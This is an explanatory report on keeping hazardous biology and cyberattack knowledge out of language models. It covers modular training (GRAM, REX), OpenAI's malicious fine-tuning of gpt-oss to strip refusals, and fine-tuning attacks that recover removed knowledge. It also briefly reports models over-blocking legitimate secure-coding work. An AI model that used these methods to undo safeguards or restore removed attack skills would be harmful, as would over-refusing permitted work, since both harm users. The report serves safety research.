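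| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, with five separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Add-ons to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure, while fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning. A developer can make GRAM stricter by letting the core learn from the restricted topics less often. When the core never learned from them, the ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on other topics. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97, and fine-tuning in that setting restored the removed topics almost completely.

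### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp, which is relatively rare, stood in for specialised code such as a company's private software. The general papers were processed in the same way as the specialist ones, so a difference in scores should reflect the subject rather than the format of scientific papers.

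Removing GRAM's modules reduced ability in the four subjects about as much as never training on those subjects. General ability stayed close to the ordinary model's, and with the virology module on, the model reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Much of the loss was in predicting specialist words. In a sentence about dormant herpes infections, the model without the module was worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly any worse at the grammar.

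Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with none of the four subjects and four with a single subject each. Filtering needs five training runs to produce these and GRAM needs one, which explains the reported fivefold saving. The modules can also be combined, so four of them give 16 versions. With all four on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. The add-ons interfered with one another when the team switched them all on.

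A custodian whose mandate covers one subject needs only two versions of the model, full and reduced. With GRAM, producing both would take one training run instead of two, which still saves a great deal of money for a frontier model. The fivefold figure applies only to a developer that wants to serve many kinds of customer.

The team repeated the virology test at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As with filtering, the larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects. They also recovered less when the team fine-tuned them. Roland and colleagues caution that these scores are relative, and that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the small ones in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at each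 of the two largest sizes. The largest GRAM model also scored oddly high on the virology it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to a change in the training procedure.

### Training with half the labels missing

Filtering removes only the documents the developer has recognised as hazardous. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half of the training data for models with 400 million parameters. For filtering, they had to treat the unlabelled half as ordinary text, so about half of the hazardous documents stayed in the training data. With GRAM, they trained on the unlabelled half with every module on.

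After the team deleted the modules, GRAM's average ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower means better removal). The add-ons also scored 0.85, because the underlying model had learned from the same unlabelled documents. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. The researchers think absorption explains the result. Once a module has specialised in virology, it also takes up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

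This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering, but the test was easier than real data would be. The team removed labels by splitting each portion of the data in half, so the unlabelled papers resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a laboratory procedure described in a forum post, and a module that has specialised in journal articles may absorb less from such documents. The team also had to make the modules much smaller than in the main test to get good results.

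### How much the tests leave open

To test durability, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced models on 512 passages from each removed subject. That is about half a million tokens, or fewer than 90 papers at roughly 6,000 tokens each. They made up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the best result. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say that, as with filtering, an attacker with much more data or computing power should be able to recover part of the removed ability.

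The fixed sample may also make the trend with model size look better than it is. Half a million tokens equalled more than a fifth of the virology text in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2 per cent of that in the largest model's. Larger models may have recovered less partly because the attack used so little text relative to what they were trained on.

All the scores measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody tested whether the 800-million-parameter models could plan an experiment or find a flaw in a program, and models that small would probably have failed anyway. In Marosi and Antal's test with Rust, text prediction recovered long before the ability to write working programs did, so the compute ratio could also overstate how quickly a useful skill returns.

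Hazardous knowledge may also overlap so much with harmless knowledge that no method can separate them. Cloud and colleagues hope that gradient routing can remove less harmless knowledge than filtering, which might have to remove most of biology to keep a model from working out how to make a weapon. But they accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm another that depends on the same knowledge. It is especially uncertain whether skill in cyberattacks can be separated from ordinary programming.

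Like filtering, GRAM does not stop a model from using hazardous text that somebody puts in the prompt. A reader raised this on LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues had posted their summary. The reply was that a developer could monitor the prompts, and that an attacker would need extra computing power to supply a whole field's literature. Monitoring works only for models that stay on the developer's computers.

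Developers also have to choose GRAM's subjects before training starts. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, postpone that choice by giving each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of neurons, which they can switch off later. A custodian could then add newly dangerous documents to its mandate without retraining the model, provided nobody had already released the model. But switching off one article removes only facts that no other article contains, so a dangerous fact found in twenty papers would remain in the model unless the developer switched off all twenty.

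### Instruction tuning and models that already exist

Roland and colleagues studied only base models and do not know whether teaching a model to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* with a related method called REX, which also works on already pretrained models.

REX applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer, copied from those the router used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then trained the model further, letting hazardous text change only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while both trained the router. Next, they removed the new experts and applied light RMU to what remained.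 Finally, they put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on 250 million tokens of instructions and removed the new experts again.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP biology. The last column shows a model that went through ordinary RMU and then the same instruction tuning.

| Model | Original | REX, full | REX, reduced | REX, full, after tuning | REX, reduced, after tuning | RMU, after tuning |
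|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 81.7 | 42.8 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 76.4 | 41.3 | 60.8 |

Instruction tuning therefore weakened the separation without destroying it. The full versions ended within five points of the originals, although the Intern-S2 version had been more than 21 points lower before tuning. The result fills two gaps in the evidence on GRAM, because these models have at least 26 billion parameters and the scores come from actual questions. Harmless knowledge was lost mainly in neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the drop in MMLU scores, which would matter to a hospital.

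On Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3, and the round of RMU then lowered it to 29.6. Fine-tuning easily reverses RMU, which may be why this model regained the most.

The model was also instruction-tuned with the new experts attached, so they could absorb whatever it learned about biology, and the tuning data left out the life sciences. Someone who downloads the reduced version and fine-tunes it on virology papers does not have those experts. The table therefore shows that a developer can finish its own training and still keep more than half of the removal, but it does not show how well the published model would resist an attacker.

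### What the trainer holds

A company that filters hazardous documents out of its training data can train and publish a reduced model without having a full one. GRAM includes those documents in the training run and removes the modules only at the end, so the company has the full model first, and every copy saved before then contains the modules. Jin and colleagues likewise note that whoever releases a REX model holds the removed experts and decides which version to expose. For a model that is already public, such as Qwen3.5, REX gives a custodian no exclusivity, because anyone can keep using the original.

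The part that needs guarding is also small. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49.2 million parameters, which take up about 98 megabytes at two bytes each. In the 5-billion-parameter model, a module would take up about 700 megabytes. Once the reduced version is public, anyone with a copy of the virology module could restore the full version without further training. A company could hand the module to the custodian and promise to delete its own copy, but an inspector would struggle to confirm that no employee had kept a file that fits on a memory stick. So the custodian would have to run the training itself, or the state would have to license and inspect the companies that do.

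With the add-ons that Roland and colleagues tested for comparison, a company and the custodian could divide the work differently. The company could filter its data and publish the resulting model, and the custodian could use its own computers to train an add-on for it on the hazardous documents. At 800 million parameters, the add-ons worked about as well as GRAM. Training the virology add-on took roughly 80 million tokens, about 0.5 per cent as many as pretraining, and half of them were general text. The company would never hold the full version, and the custodian would not need the means to pretrain a large model.

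Roland and colleagues warn that their test favoured add-ons, which may not have room for everything in a much larger collection of documents. The published model would also learn from any hazardous documents that the company's filter let through, and filtering did much worse than GRAM when half the labels were missing.

Nobody has yet had to choose between these arrangements for a frontier model. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned modular training as a possible way to make them safer. But it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

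## OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before release

The experiments on filtering and modular training mostly used small models that few people would rely on. In August 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, a model meant for wide use. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop may have.

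Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, trained gpt-oss for harm to find out how capable an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They call this procedure malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of open models had usually estimated a model's danger by counting how often it refused harmful requests, but the team objects that this count describes only the released version, which an attacker can change.

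### An attacker with OpenAI's own tools

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data, and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The earlier fine-tuning attacks on filtered and unlearned models cost between a few dollars and a few hundred. They assumed that this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues used, that comes to $8.4 million, so expertise may be a bigger obstacle than money for the richest attackers of this kind.

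The team used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and makes the behaviour behind its successful attempts more likely. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then made two further versions, which OpenAI did not release. One practised biology problems with access to web search, and the other practised capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles where the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

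The company judges such results against its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help they couldn't otherwise get in creating a known biological threat. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues tested three open Chinese models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI o3, a leading closed model of the time that the company had placed below High.

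### Results in biology

The table compares the fine-tuned biology version with human experts, o3 and the open models. For three of the tests, the expert score is the 80th percentile among the scientists who took the test. For the written answers on biological threats, OpenAI gives only an approximate figure.

| Test | Expert score | Against the expert score | Against o3 | Against the open models |
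|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% | Above | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included hands-on attempts to misuse the model, it was less reliable than o3.

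The released gpt-oss scored zero on the written answers because it refused to give any. After the team trained it not to refuse, it exceeded the expert score. Some of what it wrote may have come from the web rather than its weights, but the three open models reached similar scores without web search when testers used prompts designed to get around their refusals.

Finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure was much harder for every model. For the last test in the table, scientists wrote down procedures they had used that were not available online, then introduced an error and described how the experiment failed. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the experts on this test and on the one with published procedures, even though the team had added training material to address this weakness. These two results were the main reason it stayed below High.

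### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. OpenAI counted a professional-level challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. By that measure, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack required several linked steps. No model succeeded on any of the networks without hints.

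Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain by comparison with the biology version, which improved mostly because it stopped refusing and searched the web. But gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the cybersecurity version did not try to search in 74 per cent of its attempts. Searching helped it make progress in only 4 per cent of attempts. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in the skills needed to avoid them.

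An attacker can also try more often. The team estimated from the trend over repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably could not.

### What the biology filter achieved

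OpenAI had reduced the hazardous biology in gpt-oss's training data by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it built for its earlier model GPT-4o, and by cutting several biology datasets to about half their size.

Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores. OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data, and the researchers expected it to be better at biology once they had used the same training to stop it from refusing. The two models were about equally good at biology.

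Casper and colleagues conclude from this that the filter did not work. They contrast it with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering clearly lowered biology scores, and suspect that the difference lies in how the developers filtered. Their conclusion is a fair judgement of what OpenAI's filter achieved, but the comparison is a weak test of filtering in general. A model trained on half of a large biology collection can still learn most of what is in it. By Marosi and Antal's formula for chess, keeping half the examples would lower a well-trained model's chance of a legal reply only from about 98 to 97 per cent. Biology facts may behave differently, but there is no reason to expect that halving the dataset would leave a model ignorant.

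The comparison may not have tested the hazard filter. Wallace and colleagues say that o4-mini's data did not go through the same halving, but they do not say whether it went through the filter that gpt-oss shared with GPT-4o. Gpt-oss and o4-mini also differ in more than their data, unlike the matched pairs in *Deep Ignorance*.

Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because if removing biology text made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting it back. But they did not test this, and they list as a limitation that further pretraining on the removed documents might produce additional gains. That experiment would have been the most important one for a model whose safety depends on removal, because it directly measures how hard the removed knowledge is to recover.

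### The two reasons for releasing it

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. The company also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because other open models already scored close to it on most of the tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it.

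Neither is a claim that the knowledge was gone. OpenAI measured how much dangerous help the model could give and found that it could give some, but not enough to reach the company's threshold. In terms of the custody proposal, gpt-oss is closer to a full version that its developer thought safe to publish than to a reduced version. OpenAI needed no custodian because it saw nothing in the model that had to be withheld from the public.

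In biology, the margin below the High threshold was fairly narrow. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3, and on 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had published the safety report for ChatGPT agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology. An open model as capable as that product would have failed the first test. The true margin may also have been smaller than the measured one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and other software for organising the model's work could have improved the results. A later attacker can use the same weights with whatever tools exist by then.

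OpenAI showed a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, for example by adding the test with unpublished laboratory procedures. It declined to repeat all the tests with stronger supporting software, saying that it had already partly tried this and expected little from doing more.

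### Why a comparison with other models does not stay fixed

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found weaker than the fine-tuned version. While OpenAI was still testing, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they had caught up with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Gpt-oss was as capable as before, so the case for releasing it grew stronger only because two other companies had released their models first.

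The argument is reasonable as a claim about added risk in August 2025. If anything, OpenAI's method made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the three competitors, because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and fine-tuning would probably have raised the competitors' scores too. An attacker who could already download Kimi K2 gained little in biology from a second model of similar ability.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose that a dangerous level of skill corresponds to 60 points on some test, that the best open model scores 40, and that everyone considers an advance of 3 points too small to matter. The seventh release in a row then scores 61, though no developer has taken a step that looked significant. SecureBio measured a lead of about 3 points over DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also look at absolute risk, because a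 series of small advances could bring open models to High or beyond.

OpenAI's first reason, the fixed threshold, is meant to stop such a series. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standards. A developer with a higher threshold, or none, can release a more capable open model than any before it, and a more careful competitor can then cite that model to justify releasing its own.

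An unfiltered release would add a great deal of risk if a custodian had kept hazardous knowledge out of other open models, but little if unfiltered models were already circulating. Comparing a new release with existing open models therefore gives a developer the least reason to withhold it when custody has already failed.

### How far open models had moved by late 2026

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 per cent without tools. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, scores 93.5 per cent, according to NVIDIA. A developer making OpenAI's second argument today would compare its model with K3, and could release a model far more capable than gpt-oss and still add little to what anyone can download.

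The UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 before its weights were public. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 was also well behind those models at developing exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a software flaw. TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on an exploit development benchmark, and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. On 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20.

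The gap in these figures is less reassuring than it looks, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Those safeguards stay on in the public versions, whereas anyone can download K3. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, so an attacker would not need to remove its refusals first. The tests differ too much from OpenAI's simulated networks of 2025 for a direct comparison. Even so, K3 got halfway through an attack on a company network, while the models OpenAI tested could not complete any of five simpler exercises without hints.

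### What developers disclose

OpenAI's fine-tuning tests remained an exception for at least the rest of that summer. Casper and colleagues ranked developers that had released a model in 2025 by their Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October that year, and read the documents for the most popular model family from each of the top ten. Only OpenAI reported testing what hostile modification could do. None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist tampering or described a staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for problems.

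Careful selection of training data for safety was more common, with six of the ten mentioning it. IBM gave it a separate section in the documents for Granite 3.3. OpenAI, NVIDIA (for Nemotron Nano) and Microsoft (for Phi-4) each wrote about a paragraph, while Alibaba (for Qwen3) and Google (for Gemma 3) each wrote no more than three sentences. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE Deep and LLaDA didn't mention it. Some of the longer passages describe data for later safety training rather than what the developer left out of pretraining, although the pretraining omissions matter more for durability. As Casper and colleagues point out, a company may have selected its data carefully without reporting it, but outsiders can't check work that isn't documented.

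Even the more detailed accounts omit information a regulator would need. Model cards often do not give the amount of data removed or the computing used for filtering, so nobody can tell whether two filters differ in quality or only in strictness. OpenAI named the source of its filter and said roughly how much it cut from its biology datasets, but not how many documents the filter caught. NVIDIA notes that the original model card for Kimi K3 does not disclose the pretraining datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them. Without that information, an outsider cannot know whether K3 lacks knowledge of a hazardous subject or has knowledge that tests have not revealed.

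Moonshot was more forthcoming about K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 it announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the company cut data on hacking before releasing the weights. Moonshot also described how it measured and lowered the model's ability to write exploits, in an account that Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls frank and unusual for a product launch. But Maier notes that the account appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report, and that outsiders could not check the figures until they had the weights, which Moonshot promised by 4 November.

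The reduction is probably superficial. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training after pretraining. Cutting data at this later stage could keep the model from improving further at hacking, but whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights Moonshot started from, and fine-tuning could probably bring it out again. An attacker may not need to undo the reduction, because K3's own weights are public.

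## Cyberattack skill and general coding ability

Moonshot cut data on hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro, treating cyberattack as a subject that a developer can leave out, as other developers do with virology. But much of the danger in virology comes from particular facts, such as which mutation lets a virus infect a new host. Somebody had to discover that fact in a laboratory, and a model that never read it often can't work it out. The flaws in a program, however, are in its code, where anyone who reads closely enough can find them.

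Suppose a program reserves space for 64 characters of a user's name but copies in however many the user types. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to use to take control of the program. Programmers call this mistake a buffer overflow. To notice it, a model has to follow what each line does, keep track of the reserved space and consider unusual input. It needs the same abilities to explain to a customer why the program keeps crashing.

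Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is often a single fact or pattern, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different fields. A capability is therefore spread more widely through the weights. They argue that after unlearning, a model could rebuild security exploits from basic programming concepts. They also argue that removal could weaken defence, because a model that no longer understands security flaws might fail to recognise similar ones in new code. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but the buffer overflow shows why they are plausible.

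The two fields differ in degree. Cyberattackers also use facts, such as the default password of a particular hospital scanner. Biology also involves skill, and Anthropic found that its models predicted the assembly of a virus's shell without explicit training.

### Who may use Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are the best-known case of a company restricting a model because of its skill at cyberattacks. In April 2026, the company gave the first, Mythos Preview, only to a group of organisations that secure critical software, under its Project Glasswing programme. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link them into a complete chain.

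Access has since widened to security teams and life scientists who pass one of two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos and Fable, the model on general sale, share weights and differ only in safeguards and access, so they are not the full and reduced versions that the custody proposal describes.

Safeguards can block one subject and allow another, even though the model's weights do not separate the two. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. It could do this without retraining the model, but only because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled.

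Even there, the separation is crude. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's generally available models, including the less powerful Opus and Sonnet, block most cybersecurity work, and that the company is still trying to stop them from interrupting people who only want to write secure code. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, also from Anthropic, says that making safeguards both strong and precise is a major challenge because cyber skill has both helpful and destructive uses.

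The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the system. A bank's security team and a thief might both submit the bank's login code and ask for its weaknesses. A company that runs the model can check who is asking. Removal happens before anyone asks, so it has to deny the answer to both the security team and the thief or to neither.

Restricting a whole model can also affect people whose work has nothing to do with security. Soon after the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives, and *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the White House later cleared both models. Customers who used Fable for ordinary programming or financial analysis also lost access during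 the suspension.

### The HAWK finding

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had helped uncover a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a mathematical method of proving that a message or website is genuine. No filter could have removed this weakness from a model's training data, because nobody had written it down. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed HAWK to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

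Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For one small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK was not yet in use, and its larger versions are still impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the intended security.

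The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. Most of the human input was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. In a related project on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, another researcher mainly urged the model to keep looking for something new, and neither researcher supplied the central idea for their project.

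Withholding published work on cryptography from the training data might not have prevented the finding, because Mythos Preview could consult the literature during the project and began with an extensive review of it. A model trained without those papers might have understood them less well, but only comparing it with a model trained on them could show how much that matters. The mathematical reasoning is even harder to withhold. Anthropic regards the finding as an application of the abilities that language models have recently used to solve research problems in pure mathematics, including one that Fable 5 solved the same month.

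HAWK also shows how closely attack and defence overlap. The standards process exists to find weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme, and Anthropic told the designers about this one in June, before publishing it. If banks had already been using the small version of HAWK, the same discovery could have helped a thief forge their signatures. Cryptography is a special case, though, since many cyberattacks exploit programming mistakes rather than mathematical flaws.

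### Coding scores and attack scores

Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting programming mistakes seems to have a similar origin. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The model may still have read about security, because large collections of web text normally include reports of software flaws and discussions of past attacks. Leaving those out might have made the model worse at cyberattacks.

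Anthropic's published scores fit the view that cyberattack skill and general coding ability rise together. The table gives percentages for three models. The coding scores for the two Mythos versions come from the corresponding Fable models, and the attack scores come from models running without cybersecurity safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
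| Coding, FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Attacks from start to finish, CyScenarioBench | 61.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| Rediscovering known software flaws, CVE Rediscovery | 78.3 | 81.3 | 89.6 |

The order is the same in every row. Results from only three models, all made by Anthropic, can't establish that better coding causes better hacking, since the company may have improved its training for both. But when Anthropic switched off the safeguards on Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos-class model, it did better at attacks than Mythos 5.1. A rule that kept the weights of Mythos 5.1 with a custodian but let anyone download those of Opus 5.5 would release the model that is better at attacks.

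A custodian that held every model with this level of attack skill would therefore also hold the best programming models. Fable 5.2, which shares its weights with Mythos 5.2, also led Anthropic's comparison with competing models on a robotics test and on a set of difficult questions from many disciplines. If general progress keeps improving attack skill, each year's ordinary models will reach the skill level at which the previous year's models were restricted. The custodian's mandate would then cover almost every new frontier model, even if it mentioned only cyberattacks.

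AI companies already influence who can do security work by controlling access to their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. A security firm that failed a company's vetting would have to compete using weaker tools. If there were only one custodian, the firm could not apply anywhere else.

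### Withholding only the know-how of attack

A supporter of removal could reply that a developer need only remove the specialised know-how of attack, not the ability to read code. The difference between finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it gives this reply some support. An attacker who has found the buffer overflow must still work out an input that makes the program do something useful to them instead of just crashing.

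Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that progress in cyberattack skill and general coding ability has been uneven. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Mythos Preview could often produce an exploit that let it run any code it chose, which earlier models could rarely do.

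The advance in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, serious flaws recorded in May 2026 were 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for searching. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools.

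Good general ability also does not guarantee skill at developing exploits. Kimi K3 did very well on graduate-level science questions but could not run its own code in any of the browser tasks. Perhaps exploit development depends on techniques that a developer could withhold from a model, so that it could find flaws in code but not exploit them.

Removing a model's ability to exploit flaws would also hurt defenders. Epoch attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to this ability, because a model that can make an attack work has confirmed that the flaw is real. Without that confirmation, volunteers who maintain free software would have to sort through many suspected flaws by hand, and a hospital's software supplier would find it harder to decide which repairs were urgent.

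So far, attempts to remove cybersecurity text have mainly shown that a model can lose facts and vocabulary. Li and colleagues tested their unlearning with multiple-choice questions, and Roland and colleagues measured only how well their modular model predicted text.

Marosi and Antal came closer to testing skills, with mixed results. Filtering out text about Rust left a model much worse at writing working Rust programs, so withholding data can take away a practical ability. But their chess models learned which replies to a check were good without training on any such replies. Finding software flaws may be more like the chess case, because a model trained without text about attacks still learns the programming languages in which the flaws occur.

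Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that filtering can create durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it covers niche scientific topics. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defence. If the pattern holds for software, a filter broad enough to be durable would probably remove much of the knowledge defenders need, while a narrower filter that keeps this knowledge might be easy to undo.

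A company can also separate attack from defence by limiting what users receive. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* introduced a scanning service in which Mythos examines a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never talk to Mythos directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. The service gives hospitals and utilities some of the benefit without access to the model, but the attack skill remains in the weights, so the restriction works only while those weights stay on a controlled server.

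### How to test removal on attack tasks

To find out whether removal works for cyberattack knowledge, researchers would have to compare two models that differ only in their security training, using tasks that require a successful attack. The unfiltered model must be able to complete some of these tasks. When given no hints, OpenAI's gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack, so a version with less security knowledge could hardly have scored lower.

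Suitable tasks for testing cyberattack skill already exist. ExploitBench gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser and, for each flaw, awards partial credit for up to 16 steps towards taking control. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on its simulated networks when testers told it to and gave it network access. Researchers should also include flaws that were not yet public when the model's training ended, since a model might remember a published exploit.

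The experiment must also distinguish a loss of attack skill from a general loss of ability. Suppose the unfiltered model completes 20 steps of a network attack and solves 50 per cent of a set of coding problems, while the filtered model completes 8 steps and solves 45 per cent. The researchers could then test an earlier version of the unfiltered model, from the point in training when it also solved 45 per cent. If that version completes 18 steps, filtering has removed something specific to attack, but if it completes 8, filtering has only made the model worse at coding in general.

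Next, the researchers should give the filtered model security manuals and a search tool, and let it try many times, as an attacker would. If it then completes 18 steps, the missing text was not much of an obstacle. Barez and colleagues likewise want tests of whether a model can rebuild a removed capability by indirect means, whether its remaining knowledge can combine to recreate it, and whether the removal withstands deliberate attempts to undo it. For a model with open weights, those attempts should include fine-tuning on security texts and successful attacks.

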